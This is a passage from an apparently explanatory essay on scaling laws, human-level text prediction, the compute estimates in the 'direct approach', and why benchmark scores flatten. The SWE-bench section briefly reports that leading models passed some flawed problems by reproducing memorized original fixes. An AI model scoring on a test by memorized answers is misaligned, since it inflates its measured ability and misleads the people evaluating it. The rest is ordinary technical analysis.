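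"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also relied on extrapolation for its correction. It trained Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets at which it had compared model sizes. Its three methods of estimation did not agree exactly, and the fitted formula recommended a model of 40 billion parameters, while Chinchilla has 70 billion. But all three recommended a much smaller model than Gopher, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. The forecast was right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its size, which was enough for deciding what to train.

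Extrapolations of error rates have an additional weakness because they draw on published results from many different methods. In the best-known example, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues related published error rates in areas such as image recognition and translation to the compute used to achieve them, then projected the compute that much lower error rates would need. The projected compute requirements were so large that they judged progress along current lines to be economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

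A projection "along current lines" estimates the resources needed to reach a lower error rate with the methods in the sample. If a later system reaches the same error rate with fewer resources, the methods have improved, and the original estimate may still have been right for the older ones. As with Ord's 20th power, an enormous projected requirement is still finite, so it does not show that the error rate has a lower limit above zero.

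### Curves that bend

All of these forecasts assume that one power law, with or without a floor, describes the curve from end to end. Ethan Caballero and co-workers had earlier proposed the broken neural scaling law, in which the exponent can change along the way. With one bend, it can take the form

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^|1/f|)^(−f)

Here y is the loss or error rate, x is a resource such as compute, and a is the limit. If f is positive and x is small, the bracketed factor is close to 1 and the curve is a power law with exponent c₀. When x is large, the factor approaches d·x^(−c₁), and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The curve bends near the point where x^(c₁) equals d, and the bend is sharper when f is closer to zero. If f is negative, the curve becomes flatter after the bend instead of steeper. Each additional bracket adds another bend.

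Bends in the curve have large effects on forecasts. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 before a bend and 0.3 after it. Increasing compute a thousandfold from the bend cuts the reducible loss to about an eighth, but someone who had fitted only the earlier points would expect it to fall to about half.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the idea to several inputs that vary at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. They fitted their formula and several others to smaller runs and compared the predictions with the results of larger runs. Their formula was the most accurate on 8 of 9 language comparisons and 14 of 23 image classification comparisons, while the form used in 2022 was the most accurate on none. On Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs, the typical error in predicted loss fell from 1.7% to 0.4%.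 The error fell further, from about 7% to 0.8%, for models of the same general type trained with a constant learning rate.

A formula with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any data, so a close match to the fitted points would prove little. These errors are a fairer test because they come from runs not used in the fitting. Caballero and colleagues also compared their formula with three simpler versions that can, in principle, represent the same curves. The full version usually predicted better, which suggests that the way it combines its terms matters more than its flexibility.

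How much a better formula helps depends on the data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another alternative to the 2022 form. On one arrangement of a collection of training runs, its error far outside the fitted range was 84% lower than the 2022 form's. On a fuller version of the same collection, its error was only 6% lower, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

There is a limit to what any such formula can predict. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the network must discover which four positions matter and determine whether they contain an odd number of ones. The networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, then improve. The unified law, fitted to earlier points, correctly predicted the later improvement. But when the team simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging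 infinitely many runs, the forecast past a bend was accurate only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

More precise measurements cannot reveal a bend in the curve far beyond the data, whether progress stalls there or speeds up. A smooth curve up to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore does not guarantee progress at 10³⁰. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* that the fitted law also depends on which runs are included, so a published exponent means little without the range of compute used to fit it.

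A scaling curve is therefore much better evidence that reaching human level would take very large resources than that human level is out of reach. It gives a fair estimate of how much the next tenfold increase in compute will reduce the loss, provided that the text and the training method stay the same. It cannot show whether a loss of 1.80 is possible when the nearest data are at 2.2. Finding out requires training a larger model on the same text. At 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.85 and the replication predicts 1.92, so a single well-run experiment could distinguish between them.

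## Where human level lies in text prediction

On the next-token loss curve, "human level" can mean the loss of a person who reads a text and guesses each next token, or the level of the people who wrote the text. A model reaches the second level only if it would continue any passage with the same probabilities as the writers. In the coin example, a person who gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every toss has a loss of 0.92 nats. A model with a loss of 0.75 nats predicts the tosses better than that person but still doesn't behave like the coin, which would require a loss of 0.69 nats.

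Premise 3 puts the limit at human level. If that means the level of people guessing what comes next in a text, the premise is false, because even small models predict text better than people do. If it means the level of the writers themselves, the premise is true by definition, because the entropy of the text is the loss of a model that has copied its writers exactly. Under the formulas, reaching human level would then take infinite compute and data, and the comparison with the speed of light is at its strongest. The remaining question is how close to the writers a model has to get.

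### Shannon's guessing game

Experiments on human guessers go back to Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter, and supplied the right letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters, the person got 89 right, or 69%. In a second version, the person kept guessing until they found the letter. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess and eight took more than five. The first guess was right 80% of the time when the person could see about a hundred letters of earlier text, from a biography of Thomas Jefferson.

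Shannon wanted the entropy of English, and counting guesses only narrows it to a range. Suppose a person finds 80% of letters at the first guess and the rest at the second. Perhaps every letter was an 80:20 call, which makes the entropy 0.72 bits per letter (a bit is 0.69 nats). Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were coin tosses. That also gives 80% correct first guesses, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits. If qᵢ is the share of letters found at the i-th guess, the general bounds are

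Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

With about a hundred letters of context, Shannon's bounds came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

Neither bound is the guesser's own loss. The upper bound comes closer, because it is the loss of a predictor that copies the person's order of guesses and gives each position in that order a fixed probability. The proof of the lower bound assumes a perfect guesser, although Shannon argued from rough calculations that the bound also held for his human guesser.

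Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects divided their capital among the possible next letters at odds of 27 for 1. If a subject starts with one unit of capital and has Sₙ after n letters, the estimate is

(1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) log₂ 27

If a person bets in proportion to their own probabilities, the betting estimate is the average of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the right letter. Betting therefore measures the person's own loss, which equals the entropy of the text only if their probabilities are the true ones.

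By 1996 a statistical model had reached 1.22 bits per character, within Shannon's range. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, a reanalysis of Shannon's data, cites that result and says it was unclear whether models had already solved the problem, because the human benchmark was uncertain.

### The estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3

The best-known figure for human perplexity, 12 per word, is based on people's ratings of sentences rather than their predictions. In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) trained 24 language models on newspaper text and used them to complete 400 sentences from the first eight words. People hired online rated the completions, mixed with the original sentences, from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). A model's score was its number of 3s divided by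 its number of 0s.

The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and a score of 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' results and extended it to a score of 7.95, where the perplexity was 12. They noted that this agrees with Shannon's lower bound of 0.648 bits per letter, which gives a perplexity of 11.8 at 5.5 letters per word. But Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter would give 142, so the agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

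In a talk on GPT-3, *Numenta Research Meeting*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2020) gave a human perplexity of 12, next to 35.8 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure is for the One Billion Word Benchmark, on which GPT-2 scored about 42, but the two model scores he gave are for a different collection of text, the Penn Tree Bank.

Omohundro's figures came up in *Where is human level on text prediction*, a discussion on LessWrong that began when someone wanted to mark human level on GPT-3's scaling curve. The answer that many readers took away came from Gwern Branwen, who repeats it in a footnote to his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen had noticed the mismatch between the texts. After looking at the few other comparisons available, he guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's. GPT-3's loss on web text was about 1.73, so he put human level at 0.86 and solved

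2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048 = 0.86

Here 3,640 is GPT-3's training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and x is the multiple required. Solving for x gives about 2.2 million, or 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Branwen priced at around $10 trillion in 2020. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone would reach that much compute in 2027. If the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months, the price would fall to $1 billion by 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible.

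The algebra is correct, but the factor of two is poorly supported. Perplexities of 20.5 and 12 differ by a factor of 1.7, but the scaling curve uses loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The corresponding losses are 3.02 and 2.48 nats per word, which differ by a factor of only 1.2. On the same curve, closing that gap would take about 60 times GPT-3's compute. A human loss of 0.86 nats per token is also about half the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted to a different collection of text. Unless that floor is badly wrong, probably no predictor, human or machine, could score 0.86 on ordinary web text.

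Any of these comparisons can mislead if it mixes units. According to the essay, GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter.

Another reply in the LessWrong discussion used the same loss of 1.73 and reached the opposite conclusion. At four characters per token, that loss is 0.62 bits per character. The reply compared this with a range of 0.65 to 1.10 bits for English, taken from Levitin (1994), which refines Shannon's method, and concluded that GPT-3 was probably well past human level. If 0.65 were a lower bound on the entropy of the text GPT-3 was predicting, no model could have scored 0.62, so at least one of the two numbers did not apply to that text.

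Both conclusions depended on a human score that no one had measured on web text. Branwen's essay also puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, which is near the bottom of Shannon's range for the entropy of English. Entropy is a property of the text and its writers, not a measure of how well people predict it.

### Sixty people against the models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on the same task. Sixty people read random stretches of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the single most likely next token. After each guess, the test website showed them the right token. The participants were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, compared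 with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every participant.

Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. The strange format explains some of the gap. Shlegeris and colleagues left out the 6.3% of tokens that players could not enter, and when they counted only whole-word tokens, people came considerably closer to the models. The researchers could not tell whether tokenisation was the cause, since the filter also drops many rare names, which models predict better than people do. An earlier study they cite, which used a podcast transcript, had a similar result, with 28% for a group of 50 people and 36% for GPT-2.

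However, training minimizes loss rather than maximizing accuracy. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and one that gives it 0.9 may both rank it first, but the second has a much lower loss. Comparing people with models on loss requires a person's probabilities, and no one can write down a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

The second experiment avoided this problem by asking about two tokens at a time. Its 54 participants saw a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2. They chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. Each answer gives the ratio between the probabilities the person assigns to the two tokens, and enough of these ratios give the probability of the true token. If the vocabulary had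 only three tokens and a person thought each wrong one half as likely as the right one, the ratios would be 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the right token's probability would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5.

Because there are 50,000 possible tokens, the researchers estimated the sum from a sample generated by GPT-2, weighting each ratio to correct for how often GPT-2 produces that token. They designed the scoring so that participants did best by reporting their real beliefs about the text, regardless of what they thought of GPT-2. People did worse than the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), and the gaps between people and models were much larger than half a bit per token.

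This result is rougher than the first. It comes from 1,640 comparisons covering 120 passages, and it assumes that all participants would assign the same probabilities. With only about ten alternatives per passage, the method tends to underestimate loss, which makes the participants look better at prediction than they are. Other problems make them look worse, because some found the scoring hard to follow and a person may know a language well but be bad at expressing that knowledge as percentages. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely and claim only that it is high.

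People were reading from a screen in an unfamiliar format, while the models had practised this exact task on billions of tokens. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as a ranking of who understands English better. But the estimate of 2.2 million was about scores on this task, so the scores still count against it. Training a model with 125 million parameters takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP even on 300 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. If accuracy is a fair guide, the estimate was too high by a factor of billions.

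People still wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign a probability to every plausible one. Much of what helps with prediction, such as knowing which names and phrases are common, doesn't affect whether the text makes sense.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion had suspected that predicting web text as well as a person might require human-level general intelligence. They reasoned that if GPT-3 was already better than people at it, the suspicion was wrong, and later models might keep large blind spots. That inference is sound. Passing human guessers shows that human-level prediction was not an obstacle, but it also removes a reason to expect that a model with a low enough loss must be able to do whatever people can.

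In his essay, Branwen roughly estimates the effect of mistakes that matter but barely change the average loss. Picking "he" or "she" at random for someone called Janelle raises a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Describing someone as dead ten sentences after calling them alive raises it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. A model can more than make up for such mistakes by knowing more names and phrases, so its loss can be lower than any person's even though its stories are incoherent. To write as people do, it has to eliminate these last small errors too.

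### How much text a judge needs

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) compare models with the people who wrote the text. Their method, the direct approach, starts from the 2022 formula, in which loss approaches E but never reaches it. They write that if the law is accurate, "it would take infinite computation to get an ML model to replicate human performance". That sentence combines the first three premises. The rest of the paper is about finite amounts of compute, because no one needs a perfect replica.

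No individual person meets that standard either. The web has millions of writers, and a judge could soon tell any one writer's text from the web's as a whole by the writer's habits and favourite subjects. Barnett and Besiroglu ask instead how much of a model's output an expert would have to see before reliably telling it from a human's. Suppose a chess grandmaster needed to see 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from a human grandmaster's. The vast majority of games end sooner, so the model would pass for a grandmaster in almost any single game and would presumably play about as well as one.

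An ideal judge knows, for each token, the probability p that a human writer would produce it and the model's probability q. The ratio p/q measures the token's evidence that a human wrote the text, and the judge adds up the logarithms of these ratios. On human text, ln(p/q) averages to the KL divergence per token, which is the reducible loss R if the fitted floor is the entropy of the text. After k tokens, the judge has about kR nats of evidence.

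The judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching a chosen confidence c. At 90%, this means stopping when the odds are 9 to 1 in either direction, which takes ln 9, or 2.20 nats. Such a judge is right nine times in ten. The evidence therefore ends at +2.20 in nine cases and at −2.20 in the tenth, an average of 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Setting kR equal to this average gives

k ≈ (2c − 1) ln(c/(1 − c))/R

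The number of tokens the judge needs, k, is inversely proportional to the KL divergence, so a model with half the reducible loss, R, can write twice as much before the judge identifies it. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.24, so an ideal judge would need only about seven tokens. Because k is infinite only when R is zero, a model can finish a document of any finite length before the judge identifies it if R is low enough, even if R is above zero. The 2022 formula implies that reaching any such R takes a finite amount of compute and data.

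Human judges are much slower than this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's log-odds move by only 1/s of the correct amount at each step, and they call s the slowdown. A person who noticed only a fraction 1/s of the evidence would need the same number of tokens on average. Either way, the formula becomes

k ≈ s(2c − 1) ln(c/(1 − c))/R

With a slowdown of 50, a reader would need about 370 tokens of Chinchilla's text, or 260 words.

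Suppose a model has to write a document of 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,000 words, before the same reader reaches 90% confidence. The reducible loss has to be

R = 50 × 1.76/10,000 = 0.0088

and, with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the compute is

C = 6 × (814/0.0088)^6.51 ≈ 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP

The model would have about 540 trillion parameters and would train on about 400 quadrillion tokens, nearly 300,000 times as many as Chinchilla.

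This calculation uses only the distance from the floor, so the dispute over the floor's position does not affect it, but the result still depends on the exponents. With the constants from the later replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, the same document takes about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 200 times less.

Doubling the document's length halves the permitted R, which multiplies the compute by about 90. The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and a confidence of 90%.

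| Length of document, tokens | Slowdown 10, FLOP | Slowdown 50, FLOP | Slowdown 250, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²² |
| 10,000 | 4.7 × 10³⁷ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 100,000 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁴ | 4.3 × 10³⁹ | 1.2 × 10³⁵ |

Chinchilla's training took more compute than the smallest figure in the table, while the largest is more than 10²⁰ times Chinchilla's budget.

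### How firm the bound is

That spread reflects ignorance about the inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu used the method to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the economy, and took both inputs from Epoch staff's estimates. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. The range for length alone changes the compute by a factor of about 60 billion. The resulting distribution gave a noticeable probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust it to reflect that transformative AI had not arrived.

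Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that could narrow the range for the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would earn more for stopping early and for being right as often as they claimed. Comparing their stopping points with those of an ideal judge would give the slowdown and show whether it is the same for different models. To get a better sense of the required length, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the answer can be checked against the compute it actually took to master each game. They present their own numbers as illustrations of an untested method.

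The result is meant as an upper bound, whatever the inputs. Being indistinguishable from a competent person is sufficient for competence but not necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that programs that play Go better than any person do not play like one. Similarly, a model that writes sound legal advice in an obviously mechanical style could do the job, even though it would fail the judge's test at once. How far the real requirement lies below the bound depends on how much of the remaining loss comes from style rather than substance, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

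Barnett and Besiroglu call it a soft upper bound, but it could be too low for several reasons, the first of which is the slowdown. In the example above, a 10,000-token human document contains about 88 nats of evidence that the model did not write it, enough to make an ideal judge practically certain. The human judge misses 98% of that evidence, and some of it could matter a great deal. A false step in a proof may add only a few nats of evidence, but it invalidates the proof. If an ideal judge can't tell the model's work from a human's, it is safe to infer that the work is as good, but this inference becomes weaker as the slowdown grows.

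Another difficulty is that reducible loss measures how fast evidence builds up when the judge reads human text. When the judge reads the model's text, the average evidence per token is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which training does not measure. The two are close when the model's errors are small and evenly spread, but they can differ a lot if it makes rare, glaring mistakes. Suppose a model writes something absurd once in a thousand tokens and people do so once in a million. This adds 0.001 nats per token to the reducible loss, but about 0.006 to the evidence in the model's writing. A judge relying on these mistakes would need only a sixth as many tokens as the formula gives, so the model would have to get closer to the floor.

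The derivation also assumes that text is stationary and ergodic, meaning its statistics are the same throughout and one long sample is enough to reveal them. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back. In a long document, a contradiction on page ten may provide more evidence than anything in the first nine pages, in which case the evidence grows faster than linearly with length. The 2022 formula averages the loss over passages of limited length, so it provides no direct evidence about coherence over longer passages.

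The formula is also far outside the range of its data here. A budget of 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP is about 400 billion times the largest of the nine that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, and fitted laws have given poor forecasts over much smaller extrapolations.

Results from current models suggest the bound is loose for at least some work. When Barnett and Besiroglu were writing, the largest known training run had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP. The bound in the 10,000-token example is more than a hundred million times higher. Yet by 2026, on the figures that Romero and colleagues cite, leading models were already ahead of experts on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. To reach the bound first, training compute would have had to grow by that factor within about three years.

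Exam questions are a lenient test of the bound because they need only short answers. The table's middle figure for 1,000 tokens is 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On tasks with many steps, which are closer to writing a long document, the best agents in the same paper's figures still performed well below humans. Models could reach human level on that work with far less than 10³³ FLOP, but the direct approach does not estimate how much less.

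## Why benchmark scores flatten near the top

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, measure useful work more directly than loss does, but their scores also flatten. A typical score rises quickly to about 80% and then rises slowly. Sometimes it is approaching a limit, but scores can also level off while a system keeps improving at the same rate, as they did on the invented easy test near the start.

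### Steady progress on a bounded scale

Suppose a test has 100 questions at seven levels of difficulty, with 5, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 5 questions at successive levels, and a model answers every question up to its own level and none above it. The model starts at the lowest level, and each tenfold increase in compute raises it by one. Its scores are 5, 15, 35, 65, 85, 95 and 100. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the score follows an S-shaped curve because the test has many questions of medium difficulty and few that are very easy or very hard. The third tenfold increase adds 30 points and the sixth adds 5. A seventh would add nothing, even if the model could then solve harder problems than any on the test.

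Real models are rarely so all-or-nothing. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, gives the probability of a right answer as

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply success depends on ability, and c is the chance of guessing right. Ability has no upper limit, but P cannot exceed 1. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues for the same separation of ability from score in language models. In his model, scale raises a language model's capabilities, which determine its scores, up to measurement error.

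If guessing never helps, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. On the invented easy test, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by four, so gaining a point near the top takes much more compute than gaining one in the middle.

| Rise in score | Odds before and after | Multiple of compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 and 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% to 70% | 1.5 and 2.3 | 2.1 |
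| 70% to 80% | 2.3 and 4 | 2.4 |
| 80% to 90% | 4 and 9 | 3.8 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 and 99 | 54 |
| 90% to 100% | 9 and infinite | no finite amount |

Premises 1 and 2 hold on this curve, since the score approaches 100% and the resources needed to reach it grow without bound. But the 100% limit exists only because a score is a share of the questions. On the test with seven levels, even a perfect score required only finite resources. Whether 100% is attainable therefore depends on whether a model's slips disappear at some level of ability or only become rarer.

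A score curve can flatten in a similar way whether ability is levelling off or still rising at a constant rate. Giving the same models a harder test can distinguish the two. When scores level off well below 100%, there are three further possibilities: the answer key is wrong, the question leaves out something needed to answer it, or the models have not learned to answer it.

### When the key is wrong

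SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024, with three experts reviewing every problem. The model receives a description of a fault or missing feature and the project's code, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. The top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

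OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

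If no honest solution could pass those 82 problems and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. Gains just below that ceiling take much more compute. By the odds rule above, raising a score from 80% to 83% takes 1.4 times the compute on a sound test, but about 21 times with the ceiling, because the model has to go from solving 95.7% of the fair problems to 99.3%. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that the model had nearly stopped improving.

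Models can get past this ceiling by reproducing memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that was not explicitly mentioned in the description, and in its written reasoning, the model identified the software version that had introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems.

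The audit examined only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

Mathematics has the same problem, even though its answers are less open to dispute. FrontierMath is a set of research-level and advanced problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

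If correct answers to all 147 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored at most 58% on the original set. The true ceiling may have been higher, since some corrections may not have changed the answer. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, reports that all models' scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly the same. If that is right, the errors had lowered the scores of both strong and weak models.

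### When the question leaves something out

The programmer who could not have known the name get_annotation had incomplete instructions. With the name in the problem description, the same test would have been fair. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a general theory of such cases. If X is what the model sees and Y is the right answer, the reliability ceiling of a task is

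R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the question. The mutual information, I(X;Y), is how much reading the question reduces that uncertainty. R* is therefore the share of the uncertainty that reading the question can remove.

Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions has equal numbers of each answer, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. The wording of each question makes one answer 90% likely, and nothing else in the question helps predict the answer. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so R*, the share of the initial uncertainty that can be removed, is 0.53. A reader who always picks the likelier answer is right 90% of the time, so scores can reach 90% even though R* is 0.53.

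Majumdar's proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A model's output depends on the right answer Y only through the input X. So the output can't carry more information about Y than X does, however large the model is.

The gap below 1 has two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The closable part, δ_r, comes from missing context that someone could supply, such as a company's documents or the results of a medical test. Searching a database or asking the user for details can reduce it. The permanent part, δ_u, comes from questions whose answer depends on something with no fixed value, such as a reader's taste in poetry. In the yes-or-no example, the whole gap of 0.47 is closable if a log file would settle every question.

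Formal proofs, arithmetic and completely specified programs have a ceiling of 1 because the input determines the answer. Many different programs can meet the same specification, but Majumdar treats all programs that pass the same tests as one answer. A task with a ceiling of 1 can still be hard, because R* measures how much information the input contains about the answer, not how much computation is needed to extract it. For example, a 1,000-digit number completely determines its prime factors, but finding them can be far beyond the capacity of any existing computer.

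The theory assumes that each task has a fixed probability distribution over inputs, answers and missing context. It also assumes that the model has no access to the missing context and that any randomness in its output is unrelated to the right answer. The assumption that the model has no access to the missing context is the most doubtful. Majumdar gives missing world knowledge as one reason factual questions have a ceiling below 1, but a model that learned a fact in training can use it even when the prompt omits it.

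Majumdar acknowledges that R* can't be observed directly and offers indirect evidence from benchmark results. Top scores are nearly perfect on the mathematics tests where the best models have become hard to tell apart, but they level off well below the maximum on most writing tests. The theory predicts this pattern, though unreliable marking of creative writing could also produce it.

The theorem's bound also applies to a person who sees only X. If a doctor makes a better diagnosis than a model because she has examined the patient, her extra information gives her a higher ceiling. Giving the model her findings would raise its ceiling too.

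### When no tested model has learned the answer

Sound questions with complete information can still defeat every model that researchers have tried. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how the best attainable scores depend on compute and whether that relationship changes over time. They used results from about 7,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, after any further training that developers had added. They described this boundary with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

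q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the logarithm of compute, and y₀ + L is the level at which the curve flattens. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary was 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on the hardest problems in the mathematics set MATH, and 42% on the GPQA science questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these boundaries lasted by dividing the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting a curve to each period and checking it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, science and general reasoning, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics problems, more than the intended 2% of later models exceeded the boundary. When they tested 2,400 further models, some from as late as March 2026, the old boundaries again held on most tasks but not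 in mathematics.

A stable boundary means that the same amount of compute gave about the same best score in successive periods. More compute could still give a higher score. The sigmoid's good fit doesn't prove that scores level off, because Zhang and colleagues chose a formula that must level off, and so must the most flexible alternative they tried. They compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered, which is a sensible check on stability but doesn't test where the curve levels off.

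Zhang and colleagues also estimated the boundary by model size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the earliest date in their data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge whose boundary was stable in the comparison by compute, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of both increases may come from training on more text, which adds compute without adding parameters. Even so, later models of a given size solved problems that almost all earlier models of that size could not.

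Averages over a whole test can hide questions on which models make no progress. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for such questions in tests of 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The language part of these models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers also varied the image size. They fitted the error rate with the same form of equation Hoffmann and colleagues used for loss, including a floor, but with the size of the language part and the number of image tokens as the two inputs.

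Zhao and colleagues fitted this formula separately to perception and reasoning questions for each series of models on each benchmark, which gave 40 fits. The floor was close to zero (0.01 or lower) in 72% of the perception fits and 53% of the reasoning fits. But it was 0.20 or more in 20% of the perception fits and 33% of the reasoning fits.

The results for individual questions look less encouraging. The researchers followed each question through all the model sizes and image sizes within a series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. In 30.7% of them, average accuracy was below 20%. On these trajectories, the probability that models assigned to the right option rose by only 0.014 from the quarter of settings with the least compute to the quarter with the most. It rose by 0.239 on the trajectories with accuracy between 20% and 90%.

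Zhao and colleagues describe these questions as staying wrong at every scale they tested, but a question can average below 20% accuracy and still be answered correctly at the largest scales. For example, if a series has 24 settings and gets a question right only in the four largest, its average is 17%. The small average gain suggests that this is not typical, though some questions did improve. The probability of the right option rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1% of these trajectories and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8%. A wrong answer key could also keep a question's accuracy low at every scale.

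The fitted error floors are near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these questions are permanently out of reach. If accuracy stayed below 20% on 30.7% of trajectories, the error over all trajectories could never fall below about 25%. The near-zero floors are correct only if the slow improvement continues far beyond the largest model tested. Either larger models would eventually answer many of these questions, or many of the floors are too low.

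Testing models with 1 to 72 billion parameters can't settle whether the error would keep falling slowly or level off at a permanent floor. In InternVL, one of the two model families, the typical exponent for model size was 0.19. At that rate, the part of the error that depends on size only halves between the family's smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and its largest, with 38 billion. A single halving is too little to reliably tell the two possibilities apart. Within the tested range, a question that requires 200 billion parameters would look just like one that no model could ever answer. The tests also can't show what would happen with different training or with more time to reason about each image.

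### How many tests have run out

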